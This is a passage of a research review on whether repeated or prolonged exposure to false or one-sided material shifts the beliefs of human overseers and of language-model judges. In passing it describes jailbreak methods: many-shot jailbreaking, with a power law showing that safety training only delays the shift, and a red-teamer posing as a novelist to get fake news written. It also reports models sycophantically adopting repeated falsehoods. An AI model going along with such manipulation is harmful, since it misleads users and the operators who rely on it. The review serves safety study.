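| Public in the Philippines (1,184) | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15), false headlines | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.11) |
| Moderators, second experiment (239) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.18), false headlines | −0.15 (−0.28 to −0.02) |

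In each of the three samples that tested it, judging accuracy first cancelled the effect of repetition on false headlines. In the Philippines, people who did this rated repeated false headlines as slightly less accurate than new ones. The effect of repetition in the table was about as large in moderators as in the public, which suggests that moderating for a living gives little protection.

The second moderator experiment has the least certain result of the four. With true and false headlines combined, the effect of repetition was 0.06, and the interval includes zero. Fifty of the 289 people recruited did not finish, and the survey software did not record which group they were in. Of those who finished, 134 rated interest and 105 rated accuracy. This imbalance could be due to chance or to a higher dropout rate among people asked to judge accuracy, who may have found the task harder.

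Lin and colleagues reply that the two groups differed on only one measure, a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. Participants filled it in after the first ratings, so judging accuracy may have changed their answers. The same difference appeared in the Indian sample, where there was no sign of uneven dropout. The two public samples are also much larger than the moderator sample, and their results closely match it. We can therefore be fairly confident that an accuracy focus works within a single session.

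TaskUs has an interest in the outcome. It supplied the moderators, employs four of the eight authors, and, in its *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators*, promotes the finding as an effective way to address the problem. But the team preregistered its analysis plans and published its data and code, so outsiders can check the results.

### From one session to a working life

The experiments measured the effect of having seen a headline once, a short time earlier. The moderators did not have to decide whether a post should stay up, and they were not tested again later. A rise of 0.10 points on a six-point scale is also a much smaller change than the conversions Newton described. Repetition could still have contributed to those conversions, but the experiments provide no evidence that it could cause them alone.

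Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect may compound over many exposures and lower the quality of the data used to train automated filters. Unlimited growth is unlikely, because Hassan and Barber found that the first few exposures produced most of the effect, but neither study covers months of daily review. TaskUs also supplied data on the moderators' job experience, but Lin and colleagues do not list experience among the characteristics that altered the effect. Even a firm result on experience would show only whether experienced moderators respond differently to a new headline, not whether years of work had already changed their beliefs before the experiment.

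Another limitation is that the moderators rated how interesting headlines were, which has little in common with moderating them. Lin and colleagues point out that reviewing content against objective criteria might keep moderators alert to whether it is true. Their job would then give them the accuracy focus that the experiment had to create. The experiment can't show whether it does, because it replaced their normal task.

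The available evidence about the work suggests that the answer depends on the rule being applied. Newton reports that Facebook's contractors aimed for 95% "accuracy", measured by agreement with the people who audited their decisions. A moderator he calls Miguel made up to 400 decisions a day, spending less than 30 seconds on each. Facebook selected 50 or 60 of his about 1,500 weekly decisions for audit. Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision counted as correct.

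Performance pay strengthens the incentive to agree. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), nearly all moderators' pay depends on performance targets, and bonuses can make up a quarter of their total salary.

Many of the rules do not concern whether a post is true. Miguel had to leave up a post saying that autistic people should be sterilised, because the policy did not treat autism as a protected characteristic. A moderator applying such a rule is in a similar position to the participants who rated interest, while one who decides whether a post about vaccines is false is doing much the same as those who rated accuracy.

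Lin and colleagues propose occasionally asking moderators who apply rules like Miguel's to judge the accuracy of what they see, even when that isn't their main task. This would add little work, but the protection may fade within days, and no one in these experiments faced a moderator's usual time limit.

### Arguing for what one does not believe

Red-teamers also write false and manipulative text, which exposes them to self-persuasion, the tendency to move towards a position after arguing for it. Psychologists have usually studied this by asking students to write an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their behaviour conflicts with their attitudes, and can relieve the discomfort by changing their attitudes. Students who wrote the essay only because of instructions have an excuse for writing it, so they should feel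 less need to change. On this theory, a red-teamer who is paid to follow instructions should be fairly safe from self-persuasion.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 recruits. Most laboratories told students that their university was considering raising tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the rise, and a second group got the same instructions with a reminder that they could refuse. A control group suggested other topics for the university to look into. Everyone had at most five minutes to write.

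Students who were reminded that they could refuse were no more favourable to the fee rise than those who were simply told to write (d = −0.03, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). Both groups were more favourable than the control group, with a difference of d = 0.26 for the students who were given the reminder.

Some students had also given their opinion in an earlier session. Those who freely argued for the fee rise became 1.00 point more favourable, but the control group, which did not argue for it, also became 0.47 points more favourable. The essay can therefore explain only the remaining half-point. Most students still opposed the rise afterwards.

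Earlier studies had found much larger effects. Two meta-analyses of such experiments reported average effects of 0.81 and 0.51, and the 1983 study on which the replication was based reported 2.40 with ten people per group. The replication still supports self-persuasion, but only as a small effect. It also found that people who wrote under instruction changed their views about as much as those who had a choice, which makes the results somewhat less reassuring for red-teamers. Researchers still dispute whether feeling free to refuse makes a difference.

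It is unclear why the students changed their minds. Those who argued for the fee rise reported more discomfort than the control group. But among those who had a choice, the more uncomfortable students favoured the rise less afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they changed their attitude to feel better. A simpler explanation is that thinking up reasons for a position makes it look stronger.

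Experiments with essays about tuition fees measure support for a policy, but an overseer's main concern is whether factual claims are true. Debating competitions offer better evidence on how arguing a side affects beliefs about facts. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where teams were randomly assigned a side to argue. After 15 minutes of preparation, the debaters estimated the probability that factual statements were true, each of which would help one side if correct. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

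Debaters gave statements that helped their own side a probability 7.2 percentage points (0.26 standard deviations) higher than their opponents did. At the online events, adjudicators, who had no side, gave answers about midway between the two groups, so each side had probably moved by three or four points.

The belief was also fairly stubborn:

- The gap was still 5.1 points after an hour-long debate in which everyone heard the other side's arguments.
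- At the online competitions, about 80% of the post-debate gap remained on the second day.
- Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros did not reliably reduce it.
- Debaters with more than the median experience had a gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest.

The last result is encouraging for experienced red-teamers, but experience was not randomly assigned. People who are easily persuaded by their own arguments may stop debating. Experience made no difference to another measure, debaters' confidence that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win.

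Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that their average effect across all outcomes was about a fifth of the average in seven laboratory studies. They suspect that journals favoured large effects and that laboratories chose topics on which people's views were easy to change. In their own data, the effect also varied widely between topics. They describe an attempt to repeat one of the laboratory studies, a mock legal dispute, which produced an average effect about half the original size.

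Playing a character may weaken self-persuasion. In three preregistered experiments with 2,734 participants in total, *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* found that people who came up with arguments for an opposing view changed their attitudes less when they took the perspective of someone who held it. The proposed explanation is that arguments in an opponent's voice may rest on values the writer doesn't share, and so persuade her less. A red-teamer who imagines herself as a committed extremist might therefore be less at risk than one who looks for the arguments she finds most convincing.

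A red-teamer also has a different aim from a debater, who has to make a claim look true to an audience. The red-teamer has to get a model to produce something it should refuse, and may do so by pretending to be a novelist who needs a fake news story. The model then writes the case for the falsehood, and she only reads it. She knows it is false because she asked for it, and in the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, such knowledge on average more than cancelled the effect of repetition.

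The risk is probably greater when a red-teamer tries to talk a model into accepting a falsehood over a long conversation, because she has to keep finding arguments for the claim and answering the model's objections. This is closer to what the debaters did, though no experiment described here tested it. If the model adds plausible details she didn't ask for, she also may not know which of them are invented.

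### Distress and belief

None of these studies measured what red-teamers, fact-checkers or AI raters believed at the start of the job and again months later. Lin and colleagues call for research on fact-checkers and cite no study that tracked any of these groups' beliefs over time. Companies may have unpublished data on this.

Without such a study, we can only infer the effects from what each job involves. Fact-checkers judge whether a claim is true and then look for evidence, in effect correcting themselves, so repetition should affect them less than it affects most overseers. The same should be true of people who rate a chatbot's answers if they verify them and have enough time and knowledge to do it properly, but not if they rate only style.

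There is more evidence that overseers become distressed than that they come to believe what they review. Newton describes panic attacks, lasting fear of knives and symptoms of trauma that continued after people left the job. A moderator can suffer all of these without believing anything false. Wood suggests that distress may make moderators more open to conspiracy theories. If so, the remedy is to reduce the distress, and showing them fewer repeated claims would do little if they still had to watch violent videos.

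Desensitisation, a weaker emotional reaction to material that once shocked, is also different from belief. One former moderator, whom Newton calls Li, said that after months of trading racist jokes with colleagues he would accidentally say offensive things in public. The habit alarmed him, which suggests that his values had not changed.

Repetition can alter moral judgements as well as beliefs. Lin and colleagues cite work by Pillai, Fazio and Effron in which repeated descriptions of wrongdoing seemed more true but less unethical. They also cite a study by Effron and Raj in which people who had already seen a fake headline thought it less unethical to publish and share. A moderator could therefore become more lenient towards a familiar hoax while still knowing it is false. Her removal decisions would then look the same as those of a colleague who had come to believe it.

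Surveys of moderators could distinguish these cases if they included questions about beliefs. According to Newton, Facebook had begun by February 2019 to survey a test group about their "resiliency", their ability to recover from traumatic content and carry on working. In a follow-up in The Verge, he proposed adding a question or two about conspiracy theories. Without such questions, the survey would not detect that a moderator who was coping well had come to believe that the Earth is flat.

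## Does repeating a claim make a language model rate it as truer?

A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a repeated claim can influence its verdict only while the claim is in its context. A model judge's context can easily contain such repetition, as when ten retrieved documents all copy one article or a user keeps restating the same point in a long conversation.

### Copying a sentence and rating it

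Repetition changes a model's next-word predictions. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which continued "John took his hat and" with "left" at a probability of 31%, "went" at 19% and "coat" at 13%. If the page had already said three times that John took his hat and coat, "coat" would be a much better guess, because documents tend to repeat their own phrases. Models learn this pattern, so they tend to copy text already in their context.

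Copying makes a repeated claim more probable as wording, which is different from rating it as true. The two quantities are:

P(claim | context)

P(high rating | context, claim, "How true is this?")

Repeating a claim in a language model's context would probably make the model more likely to write the claim next, even if the context were an article that quoted a hoax ten times in order to debunk it. But a model judge's verdict depends on how true the model rates the claim. That rating might also rise, because people often repeat what they think is true, and models learn from what people write. A model might also count each copy as further evidence. However, a model's tendency to copy a claim doesn't by itself imply that it rates the claim as truer.

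A model that has just read that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* can answer a question about the film's director by copying the name. It has no number to copy when asked to rate how true the statement is from 1 to 7, so a higher rating is better evidence that repetition changed its assessment of the claim.

Repetition can affect a model's choices even when the model cannot answer by continuing the repeated text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's profession, and asked them to choose the right version by giving the letter of an option. The models normally preferred a government agency's version to a social media user's. When the user's table appeared twice, this preference flipped, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points towards the user's version.

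Two further conditions help explain why. The shift was 34 points when two users each had their own copy of the table, but only 6 when both users' names stood above a single copy. The second copy of the text mattered much more than the second source. A careful reader would give more weight to the second source, since only that could add evidence.

Schuster and colleagues used invented facts, so the models had learned nothing in training that could counter the repeated table. The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning. Repetition may well have less influence when a model has learned the relevant facts in training.

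### An illusory truth effect in GPT-3

Griffin and colleagues were the first to adapt the psychologists' experiment to a language model. They used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since retired, and wrote 100 new statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome". In each run, the model rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness. It then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first set. They ran this 1,000 times with different selections of statements and gave the same task to 1,000 people online.

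GPT-3 had no memory from one prompt to the next, so the second prompt began with a recap of the earlier statements and the model's ratings of them.

The researchers described the effect of repetition with a straight line:

r' = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating when new, r' is its average rating when repeated, and 3.5 is the middle of the six-point scale. The offset is how much repetition raises the rating of a statement that starts at 3.5. A negative tilt means repetition raises low ratings more than high ones.

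When the earlier exposure used a different scale, GPT-3's truth ratings had an offset of 0.54 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.95), compared with 0.26 (0.12 to 0.39) for people. The tilts were similar, at −0.18 for GPT-3 and −0.15 for people. A statement that GPT-3 rated 2 when new would rise to about 2.8, and one it rated 5 would rise to about 5.3.

Repetition did not reliably raise ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness in GPT-3 or in people. This rules out a mere exposure effect, in which familiarity makes ratings more favourable in general.

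When the model had already rated a statement's truth in the first phase, repetition had no effect on average. This resembles the protection people get from focusing on accuracy, but a simpler explanation is that the model copied its earlier truth rating, which the recap showed. The interval for the average effect runs from −0.36 to 0.44, so it doesn't exclude a fairly large effect.

The 1,000 simulated participants were all the same model, so their ratings show how that model responded to different lists of statements, not how language models differ. GPT-3 was also less accurate than most people on some of the material. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the highest possible, while people gave it an average of 2.0.

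### Four newer models in a simulated news feed

Three years later, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) reused the same 100 statements in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, testing the models Gemma-3-4b, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5-nano. They knew of no other direct test of the illusory truth effect in language models besides the earlier one. They mainly wanted to know whether such models could stand in for people in social media simulations.

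Each run began with an instruction to act as a user of the social network X. The model then read five news feeds of four posts each, and for each post chose whether to reshare it, comment on it or do nothing. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. With all of this still in its context, the model rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Each run used only one rating scale (truth, importance, interest or cheerfulness).

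For every statement, the researchers made ten sets of feeds with different surrounding posts and ran each set three times. They tested three of the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. They discarded 155 of the resulting 336,000 ratings because the model had refused or not followed the instructions. The table shows the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

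| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not reliable) | 0.00 (not reliable) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

We can't tell from the truth column alone whether repetition produced an illusory truth effect or mere exposure. If familiarity simply makes a model more favourable towards a statement in every way, the other ratings should rise about as much as truth. A larger rise in truth than in the rest would suggest that repetition makes the statement seem truer in particular.

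On this basis, Bouleimen and colleagues found an illusory truth effect in Gemma and a mere exposure effect in Qwen, whose importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama showed a small truth effect, but its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements as slightly less interesting, but no more or less true.

Repetition raised both Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings by about one point, enough to move a claim from "uncertain" to "possibly true". The difference between the two models is evidence about the cause, but it matters less to someone using a model as a judge, because the verdict changes with either model.

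Even the label for Gemma is less certain than the averages suggest. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted straight lines like those in the GPT-3 study. At the higher temperature, the lines predict that a statement with a neutral rating of 4 would gain 0.87 points in truth and 0.88 in importance. The averages seem to differ mainly because the importance ratings started higher, and repetition raised high ratings less.

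The same lines suggest that repetition may have weakened Gemma's ability to tell true statements from false ones. A statement it rated 2 for truth when new would rise to about 3.6 when repeated, while one it rated 6 would rise only to 6.1, so the gap would shrink from 4 points to about 2.5. If Gemma gave its low ratings mostly to false statements, this would be a loss of discrimination as well as a threshold shift. The main analysis doesn't settle this, because it combines true statements, false statements and a few opinions.

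### What the news feed experiment leaves open

The number of ratings makes the results look more certain than they are. Each model's three answers to the same prompt were practically identical, even at the high temperature, so the repeats added little information. The effects in Gemma and Qwen, about one point each, are large enough that this doesn't matter, but it might matter for Llama's effect of 0.10.

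The surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as the differences between the statements themselves. Repetition, the choice of model and the choice of scale together accounted for only 6%. A judge's rating of a repeated claim could therefore depend heavily on what else is in its context.

The experiment compared five appearances of a claim with none, so it can't show whether one appearance would have had the same effect.

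The models also chose whether to reshare the repeated statements. In a sample conversation from the paper, the model at first ignored a claim about women's colour vision, then reshared it in the fourth and fifth feeds, and finally rated it 5, "possibly true". Its decisions to reshare were still in its context when it gave the rating. Some of the apparent effect of repetition could come from the model staying consistent with those decisions, although GPT-5-nano also made such choices and its truth ratings did not rise.

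The role-play also makes these results harder to apply to overseers. A model pretending to be a social media user may give the rating it expects such a user to give. Instructions for a model judge usually describe a careful evaluator, which could make the model more sceptical. All four models are also small. Bouleimen and colleagues chose them partly because they run fast enough for simulations with many agents. The researchers note that safety training might suppress human-like biases in larger commercial models.

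### Answering questions after repeated misinformation

In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) placed a false statement before each trivia question once, twice, five times or ten times. They started with 1,000 questions and kept, for each model, only those it could answer correctly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Copies of the false statement | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
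|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| 2 | 75.9 | 64.2 | 35.2 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 71.0 | 59.2 | 28.7 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 57.8 | 26.5 | 15.8 |

In this study, GPT-4o did much better than the two smaller models, but its score on questions it could answer still fell 30 percentage points with ten copies of a falsehood. Bouleimen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 resist repeated falsehoods, which the figures don't support.

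The first copy caused about two-thirds of Mistral's total loss of accuracy but less than a quarter of GPT-4o's, whose accuracy fell much further with the second copy. In all four models, copies after the second lowered accuracy less, much as each further repetition has less effect on people.

The wording of the question also mattered. After ten copies of the false statement, GPT-4o got 68.7% of answers right when asked for the exact answer and 81.0% when asked for the "true and exact" answer. So for some questions it could still produce the right answer, and had gone along with the false statement because nothing told it not to. This is closer to sycophancy than to a changed assessment of the facts.

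Fastowski and Kasneci also measured how uncertain the models were, partly with entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over the most probable candidates for the next token, and p is the probability of each. H is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The researchers averaged H over the tokens of each answer. As the number of copies rose, all four models became more certain of their wrong answers, while their uncertainty about correct answers levelled off.

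The researchers suspect that repetition led the models to treat the falsehood as true. Copying could produce the same result, because a name that appears ten times in the context is very easy to predict as the next word. The set of wrong answers also grew with each added copy, so the averages don't compare the same questions. Under either explanation, an operator who checks only low-confidence answers will miss many of the errors that repetition causes.

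### Checking a claim and using it

In these trivia experiments, the models had to answer a question, whereas a judge has to assess an answer that someone else has given. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models can behave very differently in these two tasks. In more than ten million trials with twelve models, they measured how a suggested answer changes what a model says. Their theory amounts to this formula:

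new odds = (old odds)^w × k

The old odds are the model's odds for the suggested answer over an alternative before it sees the suggestion. The factor k is the strength of the suggestion, and w is the weight of the model's earlier view. A reasoner who followed the rules of probability would have a w of 1. On arithmetic problems, the measured values of w were between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 9 in favour of a wrong answer, and a suggestion multiplies the odds by 6. With a w of 1, the new odds are 6 to 9, so the right answer is still more likely. With a w of 0.5, the starting odds first become 1 to 3, and the suggestion then raises them to 6 to 3, so the wrong answer is now more likely. A fairly weak suggestion can therefore override knowledge the model has. The researchers also found that several suggestions in a row had less effect than their separate effects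 added together, which fits the flattening in the trivia results.

On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong suggested answers that they correctly rejected when asked separately to check them. If this also holds for repeated claims, the trivia results may exaggerate the danger for a judge that only checks claims. They would be a better guide to the danger for an agent that reads a claim and acts on it. But asking about truth directly doesn't always prevent the effect, since Gemma and Qwen gave repeated statements higher ratings when asked exactly how true they were.

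### Does each copy add belief, or is one enough?

A language model that gives a false answer after ten copies of a claim might have given the same answer after one. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) offers some evidence on this from an experiment that used records of a simulation in which language model agents scheduled meetings through shared message boards. Some agents had instructions to mislead the others and falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week.

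Chidichimo selected 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim, then asked the same model again whether the participant was travelling, each time with different messages deleted. The percentages of false answers were:

- 58% with the whole conversation in place
- 50% without the single most important message
- 41% without a random selection of messages, as many as in the supporting set
- 2% without the supporting set

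The supporting set was a group of messages that together supported the false answer. To find it, a stand-in model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored how much support for the false answer fell when different messages were removed. On average, the set contained 8.2 of the 16.8 messages in a conversation. Removing it raised the share of correct answers from 18% to 80%.

The fall to 2% shows that the false answers depended on these messages, but not that repeating the claim made them more likely. Once every copy of the claim is gone, an agent has little reason to think anyone is travelling. The 50% figure is more informative because it shows that the agents seldom needed any particular message. Either one copy may have been enough, or each copy may have added some support and the agents had more support than they needed.

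The stand-in model's scores favour the first explanation. In 188 of the 220 cases, Chidichimo classed the messages as redundant, meaning that at least two of them could each supply 70% of the support alone. Other copies could still have added something. The scores were also capped at odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the false answer, a probability of about 94%, so they would not show any confidence that further copies added beyond that point.

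The random deletions, however, suggest that the number of copies mattered, although deleting half a conversation changes other things as well. Deleting eight messages at random from a conversation of 17 would almost never remove all eight supporting messages. If any one copy were enough, false answers should have stayed close to 58%, but they fell to 41%, and the 95% intervals for the two figures don't overlap.

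The most plausible reading is that one copy was often enough to mislead an agent, and more copies made a false answer more likely. Leaving exactly one copy in place would test this better, but none of the reported retests did so. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't check how similar the messages were or how many agents wrote them. Nearly all the evidence comes from two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Kimi K2. The third, GPT-5.4 mini, supplied only seven cases and never repeated its false answer in the retests.

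A single false claim can mislead a model when it is prominent. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), researchers placed one false page at the top of the search results for agents that could also open truthful pages. Accuracy fell sharply in every frontier model they tested, while the models' stated confidence stayed high. Removing duplicates would not have helped, because there was only one copy of the false page.

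### Larger and newer models

No known study has tested for the illusory truth effect in the large models of 2026, and none has tested whether step-by-step reasoning reduces the effect. Bouleimen and colleagues tried a small reasoning model in their pilot but dropped it because its answers exceeded the length limit. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, two with at least 70 billion parameters, for anchoring on irrelevant numbers, sensitivity to order and several other biases, but did not measure the effect of repeating a claim.

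The closest evidence on current models is about how they weigh reports, not how true they rate a familiar statement. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The reports from one source ranged from fully independent to exact copies, and the prompt included every figure needed to calculate the correct probability. The researchers compared the models' answers with and without an instruction to count each source only once.

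This instruction made claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol less accurate when the reports were independent. The average squared gap between their answers and the correct probability rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. This is almost exactly the rise expected if their original answers had been correct. The smaller claude-haiku-5-5 also got worse when the reports were independent, but it improved when the reports were copies, which suggests it had counted the copies as separate evidence.

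The two larger models could therefore combine independent reports correctly when the prompt explained how the reports were related. A judge reading web pages or a long conversation rarely has that information and has to work out which reports are copies.

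## Does longer exposure move a model further?

A model judge can read a lot of one-sided material without seeing the same sentence twice, for example in a long debate, a folder of reports that all favour one conclusion, or a book with a strong political outlook. Each page often adds new arguments too. If each page moved the judge's verdict a little further, long sessions would be much riskier than short ones, and removing duplicates would not reduce that risk.

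More demonstrations can move a model much further. When researchers lengthen an argument or add documents to a model's context, the first sentence or the first document often has most of the effect.

### Learning from demonstrations

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context, called demonstrations, without any change to its weights. If the context contains ten film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the model will usually label an eleventh review in the same way. At the start of 2023, a typical context held about as much text as a long essay. A year later, some could hold several long novels, which left room for hundreds of demonstrations.

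Anil et al. (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, used this room to test safety training. They gave models up to hundreds of demonstrations of behaviour that developers had trained them to avoid, and found that the models shifted towards it along a power law:

−log p = C × n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, p is the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated behaviour, and log is the natural logarithm. C reflects how far the model starts from the behaviour, a is how quickly demonstrations close the gap, and K is the part of the gap that no number of demonstrations closes. With the illustrative values C = 4, a = 0.5 and K = 0, p would be:

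- 0.14 after 4 demonstrations
- 0.37 after 16
- 0.61 after 64
- 0.78 after 256

Each fourfold increase in the number of demonstrations, n, halves −log p. Going from 4 demonstrations to 64 raises p by 0.47, while going from 64 to 256 raises it by only 0.17. If K were 0.5 instead of 0, p could never rise above 0.61, however long the context.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that performance on harmless tasks improved along the same kind of curve, so the law seems to describe in-context learning in general, not something specific to safety training. Larger models often needed fewer demonstrations, probably because they are better at learning from context.

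### Why demonstrations add up

One explanation treats each demonstration as evidence about what the model is supposed to be doing. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, describe a model as if it began with a probability for each possible task and updated these probabilities after every example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a simple version of this idea:

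log odds = b + g × n^s

The odds compare the demonstrated behaviour with the model's usual behaviour. Here, b is the model's starting point, g is the weight of the demonstrations, and s is below 1 because later demonstrations add less evidence than earlier ones.

Suppose b = −4, g = 1 and s = 0.5. The probability of the demonstrated behaviour rises from 2% with no demonstrations to 12% after 4, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. An operator who tested a judge with 4 bad examples would see little change and might wrongly conclude that 40 would be safe too.

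This formula closely predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a correlation of 0.98 on data not used to fit it. However, Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours they expected to go from rare to nearly certain within 128 demonstrations, so other behaviours may not have such a sharp turning point.

In one of their experiments, the demonstrations paired sentences from financial news with the wrong labels, so the model had to learn new meanings for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". It learned these along a similar curve. A judge could pick up a wrong standard in the same way from a prompt full of mislabelled examples, although *AMEL* (2026) reports a flat curve as the number of earlier verdicts in a judge's context rises from 5 to 50.

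### What later models and training changed

Developers first tried training models to refuse such prompts, but according to Anthropic this only delayed the shift until the model had seen more demonstrations. Arora and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B with and without safety training. The training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not make that behaviour harder to learn from context. In the formula above, b falls while g stays the same. If b fell from −4 to −6, the halfway point would move from 16 demonstrations to 36.

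On ordinary tasks, later models do not always gain much from more demonstrations. In tests on tables of data, *MachineLearningLM* (2025) found that going from 8 demonstrations to 512 improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by about 1.8% and that of GPT-5-mini by about 4.7%. o3-mini's accuracy fell between 64 and 512 demonstrations. A model with extra training in learning from many examples improved by more than 15%, so training can make a model respond more strongly to added demonstrations, as well as delay its response.

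The effect of more demonstrations also depends on the type of task. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) raised the number of demonstrations for Qwen2.5-72B from 128 to 1,024. Performance improved on two open-ended tasks but fell on two with fixed answer options, the format a judge's verdict usually takes.

These tests measured accuracy with correct demonstrations, so a flat result doesn't show that a model would resist false ones. None of these works repeated the 2024 measurement on 2026 frontier models.

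### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

Demonstrations show a model how to behave. An overseer is more likely to meet long arguments and documents, which Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. Each model answered a question, carried out a long task, and then answered the same question again with the task still in its context. There were four tasks:

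- **Debate:** two models from different families argued opposite sides of a question.
- **Persuasion:** one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind, using a single technique such as facts or empathy.
- **Reading:** the model read and summarised up to 80,000 words of political writing.
- **Research:** the model searched the web for material about the same writings and summarised what it found.

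The debate and persuasion questions came from moral dilemmas and from requests that some models accept and others refuse. The reading and research questions were 51 survey items on political issues such as gun control.

They also tested whether the models would act differently. In one scenario, the model played a border official with software tools for approving or denying entry. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which position the action reflected. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's stated view changed, then the percentage in which its action did.

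| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
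| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed its stated view in more than half of the debates and nearly three-quarters of the persuasion attempts that used facts. With the other four persuasion techniques, it did so between 61% and 66% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, its agreement moved an average of 29 points away from its starting side after either debate or persuasion with facts. Reading affected GPT-5 much less. Grok 4 changed its stated view in 27.2% of cases after reading, the most of the six models.

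Every model's stated views changed less after research than after reading. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries instead of reading whole books.

The researchers then measured the effect of persuasion on GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet after different numbers of rounds, from two to ten. The models' stated views changed early and then levelled off, but their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Measuring only stated views would have missed these later changes.

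In the reading experiments, the researchers compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive works. Reading more of the conservative works generally produced larger shifts, while the progressive works tended to have an effect early or not at all. One reason may be that the models already leaned progressive, so they had more room to move in the other direction. The researchers chose works that had already produced visible shifts, so the results don't show how a typical book would affect a model.

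### When a change of mind is not an error

These results show that a long task can change a model's answers, but not that it makes them worse. The moral dilemmas were meant to have several plausible options and no obviously correct answer. In one, a city must decide whether street artists can hold a loud performance without all the required permits. A model that changes its answer after reading about the neighbours' lost sleep may have responded sensibly to a good argument.

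For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues chose requests on which the models disagreed, so a model that changed its answer could be correcting a mistake. They note that Claude 4 Sonnet often refused these requests, which made it more likely to persuade its opponent that they might be harmful. Some of GPT-5's large shift may therefore have been towards caution.

The actions are also hard to interpret. In a published example, the model denied entry to an applicant whose documents were missing, and GPT-5-mini recorded this as support for stricter immigration controls. The model may just have been following the checkpoint's rules.

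Some answers might have changed even without a long task in between, and the procedure had no comparison group that did an unrelated task of the same length. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated political views after research, so random variation probably explains little of its shift on those questions. Answers to the moral dilemmas may be less stable, because the options were meant to be evenly matched.

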